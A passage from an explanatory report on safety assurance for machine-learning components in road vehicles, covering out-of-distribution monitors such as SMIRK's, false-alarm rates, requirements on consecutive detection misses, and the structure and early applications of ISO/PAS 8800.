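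A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, for instance from its GPS position. In operation, the wrapper looks up the leaf for the current image and combines that leaf's bound with this probability. A cautious method is to add them. If the car is driving in rain and darkness with a 1% chance of being outside the scope, the error probability is at most 6.8%, even if the network is always wrong outside the scope.

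Unlike a raw confidence score, this figure has a clear statistical meaning, and developers can obtain it for a network that they bought and cannot inspect. But the bound applies to the average image in a leaf and is valid only if the test images are representative and independent. Two hundred frames from one drive contain much less information than 200 from separate drives. A wrapper that considers weather but not clothing would also have given the road worker in the SMIRK tests the same bound as everyone else. Finally, slightly heavier rain can change the estimate abruptly if it moves an image across the border between two leaves.

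### SMIRK's monitor for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. It does not need labels for unfamiliar inputs, which helps because nobody can collect examples of everything a car might encounter.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, checks for unfamiliar inputs with an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Borg and colleagues trained it on the same pedestrians as the detector, so it rebuilds similar pedestrians well and other objects badly. If the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection.

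The team reached this design by trial and error. When the monitor received the whole camera image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cylinder on the road, which changed the result too little. The team therefore gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. The monitor was also unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They attributed the problem to a shortage of close-up training images.

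The results differed greatly between the two test sets, which contained different human figures. False detections here are boxes the detector drew in the wrong place or around the wrong object.

| Images within 80 metres | False detections, without and with monitor | Missed pedestrians, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, two figures | 444 and 13 | 173 and 193 |
| Verification, three figures | 330 and 23 | 210 and 2,972 |

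In the internal test, the monitor removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses. In the verification test, with the same threshold, it added nine misses for every false detection it removed. Most of the new misses were images of the road worker. A developer who had seen only the internal test would have thought the monitor had almost no side effects.

### Tests on other networks and other streets

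Several members of the SMIRK team had worked before on monitors, which they called "supervisors". *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common test framework with four data sets and seven measures. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared three monitors on four image-recognition networks trained to classify small photographs of everyday objects. The unfamiliar inputs were other photographs, pictures of house numbers and random noise.

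The researchers set each monitor to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and measured the share of familiar images it wrongly rejected. That share ranged from 0.54% to 99.76%, and both extremes came from the same monitor, tested on random noise with two different networks. In the network with the 99.76% rate, noise produced a stronger response than real images did, so the monitor classified the noise as familiar. When the unfamiliar images were photographs, the monitors wrongly rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar images. Some object classes appeared in both collections, which made this task harder.

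Small changes to a network could also change how well a monitor separated familiar from unfamiliar images by up to 20%, even when the network's accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A carmaker that retrains its detector therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the detector's accuracy has barely changed.

Street scenes followed in Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from mostly German cities. For each class, the researchers took the network's outputs for correctly labelled training pixels and calculated their mean μ and their covariance S, which describes how the outputs vary together. The monitor then measures how far the output o for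 a new pixel is from this group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

The formula gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training outputs hardly vary. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the pixel. A stricter threshold should leave fewer errors but also fewer usable pixels.

For the test, the researchers assumed that the risk could be at most 15% and that the monitor was required to keep at least 50% of the pixels. They defined risk as one minus the overlap score, which is the area shared by the prediction and the correct label, divided by the total area the two cover.

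| Test images | Overlap score before rejection | Pixels kept at 15% risk | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other German cities | 80–82% | 98–99% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, validation set | 71–75% | 46–93% | 2 of 3 |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 53–69% | 0–43% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | Under 1% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | Under 1% | 0 of 3 |

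On the BDD100K images, the best network could reduce its risk from about 43% to 29% by rejecting half the pixels, but reaching 15% would have meant rejecting nearly the whole image. For one network, a stricter threshold raised the risk on several sets because the monitor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones.

A2D2 also comes from Germany, so distance from the training cities does not fully explain these results. Henriksson and colleagues point to differences in cameras and labelling. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so part of the measured error may come from the labels rather than the networks. But the test was too generous in one respect, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds for each image, which they concede is not feasible in a moving car. Developers would have to choose a threshold beforehand, without knowing which streets the car would drive on.

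### About 1,800 false alarms an hour

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms on the road, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second, one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar frames but wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. No monitor in the 2022 comparison did this well on real images.

| In one hour | Frames | Alarms |
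|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Familiar | 35,996.4 | 1,800 |

Only about 0.2% of the alarms are right. In general, if r is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of familiar frames that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 5% to about one in 10,500, a more than 500-fold reduction. Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which obscures the problem. In such a test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

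The calculation treats every frame separately, but an unfamiliar object usually stays in view for a while. One unfamiliar frame in 10,000 could mean a single encounter of 36 frames, or 3.6 seconds, every ten hours. The monitor could therefore combine frames. If it raises an alarm only when it flags at least four of the last five frames, and its errors are independent, false alarms drop to about one an hour, and it still catches an unfamiliar object in 98% of the five-frame windows that show one. Waiting for five frames takes about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

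Successive frames look too alike for their errors to be independent. In SMIRK, an object that the monitor has rejected once also stays rejected, even if the rejection was wrong. The team could accept this rule in a world with one object at a time. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5% per frame, the rule would reject 64% of familiar objects within two seconds. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends uncertainty wrappers to results that combine several measurements.

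### Checking behaviour over time

A monitor can also check whether the detector's output makes sense from one frame to the next, without measuring how familiar the image is. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested such a monitor in a driving simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In one failure, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

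These are good results from a small test. The true detection rate could be from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios, or about two false alarms an hour if each scenario lasted a minute. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A consistency rule cannot catch an error that the detector makes consistently, and it does not help when the detector never reports the pedestrian.

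Different sensors are more likely than successive frames to fail independently. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the combined system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would require about 100 times as much data. But if a condition such as dense spray blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the miss rate would be ten times as high. Developers would be unlikely to see such an encounter in a sample of 1,000.

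### What the car does with an alarm

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the car's response. Yang and Wang distinguish a controlled emergency stop, a switch to a backup system, and a milder response of slowing down, increasing the following distance and alerting the driver. A car could not make 1,800 emergency stops an hour, but driving slightly more slowly after each doubtful frame might be tolerable. Developers can reserve the strongest response for alarms that persist or that a second sensor confirms.

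Developers must also decide which response is safe. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the car does not brake, because the monitor is meant to prevent ghost braking and the driver is still responsible. In a car without an attentive driver, the same choice could be fatal. Henriksson and colleagues (2024) stress that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and that the car should continue more cautiously.

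Another remedy is to restrict where the car may drive. Ullrich and colleagues describe this as one of two options when data from operation contradict the assumptions behind the training data; the other is to change the method. BMW's level 3 system, for example, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A map and a speedometer can check such limits with far fewer false alarms than a learned monitor. They would also have detected that the German sign reader in the example was on American roads.

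A narrower domain makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, which reduces the danger but also makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If only one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor is no better than before, just 0.02% of its alarms are correct. The monitor may improve, however, because the familiar images in a narrow domain are more alike.

### Uncertainty in the safety argument itself

A developer who includes a monitor in a safety case has to show that it works. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examined how much confidence such an argument deserves. They used a four-level scale of uncertainty from Dow's work, which can be applied to a monitor.

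| Level | Question about the monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | How much do its results vary by chance? |
| 2 | How wide is the confidence interval around its detection rate? |
| 3 | Are the test images valid and complete evidence about the road? |
| 4 | Do the developers understand what makes an input unfamiliar and how this causes errors? |

More test images reduce the uncertainty at the second level but may not reduce it at the third and fourth. SMIRK's internal test had more than 100,000 images within 80 metres, so its confidence intervals were very narrow, but the results did not indicate what would happen with the road worker.

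Burton and Herd found three weak points in arguments that rely on out-of-distribution monitors. Developers cannot define an unfamiliar input precisely if they cannot fully define a familiar one, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there is little evidence of how well the monitor catches them. Finally, developers may not know how much such inputs contribute to the overall failure rate. SMIRK's detector, for example, rarely missed the road worker on its own, so most of the images of him that the monitor rejected were unfamiliar but harmless.

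Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests, including synthetic images, and experiments on whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors. They also suggest simplifying the task, for example by detecting all obstacles, human or not. They think developers may eventually make a convincing case for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task, or for a well-understood system in a complicated environment. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". They base this judgement on an analysis of arguments rather than on experiments, but the tests of monitors so far give little reason to dispute it.

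Like Burton in 2018, they would start with tight restrictions and relax them as evidence from operation accumulates. As with staged tests, developers would need about 300 unfamiliar encounters without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below 1%. At one encounter every ten hours, this would take 3,000 hours of driving, which a fleet could easily do. But a monitor that evaluated each frame separately would raise about 5.4 million false alarms in that time, and someone would have to find the 300 encounters among them. Combining frames could reduce the false alarms to a few thousand if the errors were independent, but reviewing the alarms would still not reveal encounters that the monitor had missed.

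## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for, December 2024

Much of this research was still appearing when ISO's road-vehicle committee registered a project on AI safety on 10 September 2021. Saint Lucia's standards bureau gives that date in its listing, *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (SLBS, 2021), along with a planned scope that already ranged from safety requirements and data quality to tools and testing. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, expected publication by March 2024, but ISO/PAS 8800 came out nine months later, in December.

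### Where the document came from

ISO/PAS 8800 can be traced partly to *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper that eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, published in 2019. It had an appendix on deep neural networks in safety-related parts of a car. ISO adapted the paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in 2020. In April 2025, ISO replaced the report with a Technical Specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. The specification covers the safety of a whole automated driving system, from the choice of acceptable risk to operation on the road, and its Annex B deals with AI.

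ISO/PAS 8800 also draws on SOTIF's Annex D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning". In the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee explains that it wanted to harmonise the concepts in that annex and Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, and to add specific guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence for machine learning. The committee in turn calls Annex B an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It developed the two documents in parallel, and ISO/PAS 8800 appeared four months earlier.

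Experts from industry and universities in 17 countries wrote the PAS, according to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* by the testing company UL Solutions. Simon Burton convenes the working group and led the document's development, according to his AcademicJobs profile, *Simon Burton*. His work on safety arguments appears throughout the research of 2017 to 2023. Burton, Hellert and colleagues, who came from Fraunhofer, Continental, Volkswagen and other organisations, had also written about acceptance criteria for learned functions and the evidence needed to support them.

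ISO does not publish the names of working group members, so it is hard to say which other researchers took part. Richard Hawkins, first author of the AMLAS guidance, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's Subcommittee 32, but that committee is separate from the working group.

The table of contents shows Burton's influence. In 2022 he published a causal model of failures in machine learning and four categories of evidence. The PAS also has a causal model, and a subclause called "Categories of evidence". Because he had a leading part in both the PAS and this literature, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

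### An argument for each project

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for building an assurance argument for the particular project. ISO writes that detailed requirements on the process or the product are "not possible" for AI, because its uses in cars are too varied and the technology changes too fast. ISO 26262, by contrast, contains tables of methods for each ASIL.

The best public account of what developers must do is Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. It lists 29 requirements across four phases: deriving safety requirements, designing the AI system, managing data, and testing. None contains a numerical limit. For example, developers must justify that the chosen type of model can meet its safety requirements, define "sufficient" measures to ensure that it does, and argue that these measures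 are effective.

The SMIRK team had removed the word "sufficient" from its data requirements because it was too vague. The word is harder to avoid in a general standard, because a measure that is sufficient for a battery sensor may be useless for a camera. A fixed list of methods would also have gone out of date quickly. But without one, an assessor must judge each argument on its merits, and two companies can follow the same document with very different amounts of evidence, as they can under SOTIF.

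### What stays with the older standards

The PAS applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers dangerous behaviour in AI elements caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The committee tailored or extended clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of a network's weights. It extended SOTIF to address functional insufficiencies, such as a network's failure to learn to recognise people in wheelchairs.

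In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system is a part of the vehicle that contains one or more AI components, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025). These components may be trained models, or steps that prepare a model's input or process its output.

| Part of an automatic emergency brake | Main document |
|---|---|
| The whole braking function | ISO 26262 |
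| The AI system that detects pedestrians | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The trained network inside it | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A hand-written filter that prepares the camera image | ISO 26262 |

An emergency brake also needs SOTIF because it relies on complex sensors. Skoglund and colleagues apply only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned component that estimates a battery's charge, since it doesn't need SOTIF. ISO gives an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance as a similar example of a system that the PAS covers but SOTIF does not.

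Hazard analysis is outside the scope of the PAS. In the introduction, ISO assigns the identification of hazards and safety goals to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, SOTIF or ISO/TS 5083, although Chen and colleagues describe the PAS as including it. Work under the PAS starts when the AI team receives a set of safety requirements. Werling and colleagues point out that this assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the component.

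A component can fall under the PAS even when its hazard analysis gives a low grade. Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A car offers hands-off driving on motorways only. On a smaller road beside the motorway, its perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the function to the driver, who accepts. The analysts graded the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so ISO 26262 assigns the label QM instead of an ASIL. SOTIF leaves out exposure, and because severity and controllability are both above zero, it requires developers to examine the remaining risk. The engineers conclude that ISO/PAS 8800 applies in full to the learned component despite its QM label. The same reasoning could bring many driver-assistance components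 into the PAS.

### From a root cause to a collision

Safety engineers reduce risk by tracing how a cause leads to harm and interrupting the sequence. ISO 26262 does this for faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 needs an equivalent for the insufficiencies of a trained model.

ISO describes its causal model as a way to understand where functional insufficiencies come from, and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Burton published the 2022 version in detail. A limitation in the training data or design of a machine learning model leaves it with an insufficiency, which certain inputs expose, causing a wrong output. A later processing step may catch the error, for instance by comparing the output with data from a second sensor. If it does not, the AI system does something unsafe.

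The road worker in the SMIRK tests illustrates the sequence.

| Link | What happened or could happen | How developers could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | None of the three training figures wore work clothes | Specify clothing in the data requirements |
| Insufficiency | The monitor had not learned that such clothes are ordinary | Measure results for each kind of clothing |
| Triggering condition | A road worker appears within 50 metres | Exclude roadworks from the operational design domain |
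| Output error | The monitor rejects a correct detection | Require several rejections before ignoring a person |
| Unsafe action | The car does not brake | Let a second sensor trigger the brake |

In the simulated drives, the car braked for him anyway, so the sequence ended with the output error.

The example also shows a weakness in Burton's model. He counts the rejection of unfamiliar inputs among the steps that catch an AI model's errors, but here the error arose in the monitor itself. Developers therefore have to analyse a learned safety measure as carefully as the AI model it protects. The PAS allows for this because it covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function.

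Burton's model is more useful in practice than a general instruction to improve accuracy, because a team must trace each error to the link that produced it, and different links need different fixes. More images would help with the work clothes missing from the data, but not with a pedestrian whom the camera cannot resolve at 80 metres.

### A life cycle with a way back

The V model assumes that developers can complete a specification before they build. The PAS keeps the V but makes it iterative. According to the Qualcomm engineers, the team starts on the assurance argument and the safety requirements, then manages the data and develops the model, then tests the model and monitors it in use. The team can return from any stage to an earlier one.

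The most important feedback goes from the AI developers to the engineers responsible for the wider system. According to Hawkins, developers must report when the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space, the set of inputs it is specified to handle. Skoglund and colleagues list likely reasons for these shortfalls, such as a lack of suitable data, poor generalisation to new conditions, or too little evidence to be confident. The system engineers can then restrict the conditions of use, add a different type of sensor or build in redundancy.

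This is a sensible way to handle a component that cannot be perfect, and it makes known weaknesses part of the formal documentation. But the AI team may be tempted to ask for easier requirements whenever the model fails, so the vehicle engineers need a firm limit on the total risk. The PAS relies on other documents to set that limit.

### Deriving requirements for a trained component

Before the PAS, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues observed in *The missing link* (2021) that safety requirements for automated driving apply to the vehicle, while the new safety cases for machine learning covered single components. They worked with the car-parts supplier DENSO to develop a template for an argument connecting the two.

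Under the PAS, developers first define the input space. Hawkins divides this into a description of the world, such as roads, weather and lighting, and a description of the data, such as image size and resolution. Developers then refine the requirements from the vehicle engineers. Each refined requirement must trace back to an original requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. Developers must also justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to achieve the original ones or to prevent or reduce the insufficiencies.

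Burton writes the idea behind this as a formula:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A is the set of assumptions about the input, M(i) is the AI system's output for input i, and G is the guarantee the output must meet. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that the person is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and G that the bounding box is within 50 cm of the true position. Developers can't prove this for every possible image, so they accept a system whose output meets G for a high enough share of the inputs that satisfy A. Burton warns that any such share is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on the road.

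Hawkins works through the example of a stop-sign detector. The vehicle-level analysis limits the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins derives the detector's requirements from that limit and the car's braking distance. The detector must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A third requirement limits false detections.

A developer cannot train a network directly on metres and missed signs, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the signs, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes. The detector must reach 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, and on damaged or partly hidden signs.

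The translation is convenient but loses information. A detector could reach 0.90 with few misses and many false detections, or the reverse, and the two kinds of error have different consequences on the road. Hawkins accepts that someone must justify the threshold, and has the developers weigh misses against false detections when they choose among trained models.

The Qualcomm engineers derive requirements from more sources in their hands-off example. They first require the car to use several kinds of sensor to confirm it is on a permitted road. For robustness, they limit the loss of accuracy to 1% when the GPS position is off by 5 metres. For fairness, they limit differences between urban, suburban and rural roads to about 2 percentage points. They also use a safety analysis to derive a requirement that the car alert the driver and slow down if its confidence falls below 0.80.

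One of their requirements sets two error limits that can conflict. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second, which makes 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false ones. The list is meant only as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to define what counts as one error before it could test the component against this requirement.

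### Five misses in a row

The safety of a pedestrian detector depends on the same question. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so full braking must begin within 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds. If the software and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to respond, the detector has 0.4 seconds to find the pedestrian. With a camera that delivers ten frames a second, it must do so by the fifth frame. If it succeeds only on the sixth, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h.

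Suppose the vehicle engineers allow the system to fail in at most 1% of such encounters, as in the earlier example of a SOTIF target. The detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, which is the rate Hawkins permits for stop signs. If p is the miss rate per frame and s is the probability that another miss follows a miss, then

P(five misses in a row) = p · s⁴

If the frames were independent, s would also be 5%, and the result would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But successive frames on the road are not independent. If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the result is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2 in 100. That is twice the permitted rate and 65,536 times the rate for independent frames.

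| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Five misses in a row | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent frames) | 0.00003% | Yes |
| 50% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 80% | 2.0% | No |
| 100% | 5.0% | No |

The last row describes a detector that always misses one pedestrian in 20 and never misses anyone else. All four detectors have a miss rate of 5% per frame, so a test on single images in random order would not distinguish them, however many images it contained.

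The requirement therefore has to cover sequences of frames. When a pedestrian steps out at 25 metres, the detector may miss the pedestrian in all of the first five frames in at most 1% of encounters. With s at 80%, developers could meet this by reducing the miss rate per frame to 2.4%. They could also leave the miss rate at 5% and reduce s to 67%, perhaps by adding a second detector that tends to fail on different people.

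The requirement also means that the test set must contain video of separate encounters. As with staged tests under SOTIF, developers would need about 300 encounters without a failure. They would also need a failure limit for each relevant group, because otherwise the failures permitted in 1% of encounters could all involve road workers.

In 2022, Burton asked for requirements to state how many consecutive errors a system can tolerate. Gauerhof and colleagues had already set such a limit in 2020 for a camera recording 30 frames a second, requiring that the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame out of five. They reasoned that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Their rule doesn't specify an acceptable probability of failure, so a single violation would break it. The SMIRK team made the rule testable by requiring the detector to meet it in 99% of cases.

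Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York make a more complete attempt in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025). Their example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. They start by requiring that the car leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive that the estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. Their format for a requirement has separate fields for the measured quantity, the limit, the number of inputs, the failure probability and the confidence.

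The last step of the derivation is less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues model errors that become more likely as they persist, and calculate that the network needs an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, citing test results and other safeguards in the car. An assessor can follow the reasoning to 97.3% but would have to take 88.9% largely on trust. They also acknowledge that no probability covers a systematic blind spot, such as an input on which the network always fails. Developers must find and remove such failures before release.

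None of the requirements in Hawkins's list mentions runs of errors. Developers have to address them only indirectly, because they must justify that the refined requirements achieve the original ones. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many frames of detection the car needs for each sign, but the component's requirement is still an average over frames. A careful assessor should ask about runs of errors, but others might accept the average.

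### A life cycle for the data

The PAS defines a separate life cycle for training data because the data replace part of the specification. Developers write requirements for the data set, design it, build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. They must trace the data requirements to the AI system's safety requirements, as the SMIRK team did when it followed AMLAS. They must also do a safety analysis of the data set, looking for gaps or errors, what causes them, and whether they could violate a safety requirement.

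For the pedestrian detector, the team might start such an analysis from the requirement about five consecutive misses and ask which gaps in the data could make the network miss the same person repeatedly. The data might lack certain types of clothing, unusual postures or people who use wheelchairs. A random labelling error in one frame is less important. The requirement helps the team decide which gaps are worth fixing, while a general demand for "complete" data would not.

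Hawkins shows that the requirements are hard to satisfy even in an example. The developers train the British stop-sign detector on about 52,000 images of German roads with 43 classes of sign. They remove signs that do not exist in Britain and confirm that the cameras are comparable. The checks do not mention that Germans drive on the right, so most roadside signs appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in Britain. The detector might still work, but the developers should test whether this difference affects it.

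Completeness is a bigger problem, as the road-sign example from AMLAS shows. Hawkins requires samples for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes up to 74,304 combinations for the 43 classes, more than the number of original images. The developers find too few images with heavy rain, so they generate artificial ones, partly with a generative model, and check a random sample for realism. A person can judge whether a picture looks like rain, but not whether it differs from real rain in a detail that matters to the network.

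### Tests and safety analysis

Developers must test each AI component that can run on its own, and then the integrated AI system. Each component test needs a pass/fail criterion. The PAS adopts several methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, including tests based on an engineer's guess at likely errors and tests at boundary values, which the Waterloo group had already judged usable for trained components.

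Other methods are specific to trained models. Skoglund and colleagues describe searches that use the model's internal calculations to construct difficult inputs, and tests that add noise to measure how quickly performance declines. Developers can also retrain on several different splits of the data to see whether the result depends on a lucky selection of images. Simulation can supply rare cases if someone has compared it with real data.

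As in AMLAS, people outside the development team prepare the verification images, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model meets the required score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins wanted to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The haze result alone does not show this, because it includes no comparison with human drivers. But the system engineers can use the 0.5 limit, for example by switching the function off in thicker fog.

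Passing these tests is called verification. Validation then confirms that the AI system still meets the original safety requirements after developers integrate it into the vehicle system. A pedestrian detector could pass verification but fail validation if the brake controller waits longer for confirmation than the AI team assumed.

In safety analysis, engineers look for weaknesses that tests may have missed and for the causes of those the tests revealed. They can adapt established techniques such as fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which traces each possible failure forward to its effects. The PAS also includes an example of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. Engineers using STPA model the system as a set of controllers and identify when giving or withholding a command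 would be unsafe, for example when the software doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, when a test fails, engineers estimate the effect on safety, look for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model, and then choose a remedy. This process follows the causal model in reverse, from the error back to its cause. It works best when people can tell what caused an error, which they often cannot do with a neural network. If retraining with more images removes the error, that is some evidence that the data were at fault, but the retraining may also have changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

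### Monitoring, retraining and tools

The assurance argument continues after the car is sold. Clause 14 covers collecting data from cars in use, evaluating new risks, and periodically reassessing the argument. According to the Qualcomm engineers, developers need a defined process for responding to an unacceptable risk and must have any modified AI system approved again before release.

Renewed approval matters because a small update can invalidate earlier evidence, as Henriksson and colleagues found with monitors. A carmaker that adds images of road workers must therefore repeat the tests for all other people. This makes frequent updates expensive, and a company may be tempted to postpone a useful correction until it has enough changes to justify another round of tests.

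Clause 15 covers trust in the software that developers use to build and train a model. A mistake in such a tool can affect every model it produces. The model may also behave differently on the car's chip than on the computer that trained it, for instance if the chip works with less precise numbers. Hawkins lists a requirement to identify such differences and evaluate their effect on safety. According to its scope, the PAS gives no specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI. A team that generates images with an AI model, as in the stop-sign example, therefore has to find its own way to justify using them.

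### What is required and what is advice

The PAS has 110 pages of main text and 56 pages of annexes. All eight annexes are informative, so the requirements are all in the main text, mixed with guidance. Clauses 7 to 15 each have a subsection called "General requirements", and much of the rest is explanation and examples.

Both parts include the research described so far. The Annex G subheadings in the table below come from ISO's August 2024 draft, because the official preview of the final version lists only the main title of each annex.

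| Place | Subject | Related research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 9.5.2 | Safety requirements to manage uncertainty | Kläs on sources of uncertainty, Burton and Herd on confidence in arguments | Main text, outside the general requirements |
| Clause 11 | Data sets | Data requirements in AMLAS and SMIRK | Main text, with requirements |
| Annex B | Example of an assurance argument | The 2017 argument by Burton and others, AMLAS templates | Informative |
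| Annex D | Safety-related properties of AI systems | Properties such as robustness in Burton's work | Informative |
| Annex G.3 | Out-of-distribution data and changes in the data over time | Monitors for unfamiliar inputs | Informative |
| Annex G.4.4 | Calibration and estimates of uncertainty | Temperature scaling, uncertainty wrappers | Informative |

The third column shows matching subjects, which does not prove that the committee drew on a particular paper. Annex B contains one refinement that the 2017 argument lacked. The draft lists "assurance claim points", which mark parts of an argument where developers should separately justify relying on that part. The examples are an assumption, a step of reasoning and a piece of evidence. In the pedestrian case, a developer might mark the assumption that frames fail independently and then have to justify it.

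Annex C compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki had done six years earlier. The draft version covers Part 4 (system level) and Part 6 (software). Annex F is about identifying software units within neural networks, a problem the Waterloo group had raised in 2017. The draft of Annex G includes a section on "alignment of intention", part of what *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) calls a few short sections on value alignment.

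Under this division, the pedestrian detector's developers must define a data life cycle, trace their data requirements to safety requirements and report known weaknesses. They do not have to fit a monitor for unfamiliar inputs or calibrate the confidence scores if they can argue convincingly that other measures are sufficient. It was reasonable not to make monitors compulsory, given how badly some performed in tests. But a developer who omits one still has to explain what the car will do when it meets something the network has never seen.

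## First applications, criticisms and the rewriting of ISO/PAS 8800, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, six months after ISO published the PAS, Skoglund and colleagues from the Swedish research institute RISE presented an early worked example, applying ISO 26262 and the PAS to a learned component that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The component has only three inputs and one output, which makes it a much easier case than a pedestrian detector.

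### Estimating a battery's charge

Conventional software estimates the charge from the current flowing in and out of the battery, added up over time, and from the battery's resting voltage and a physical model. The network instead reads voltage, current and temperature over 300 time steps and outputs the charge as a percentage. The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may keep charging a full battery. The battery can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

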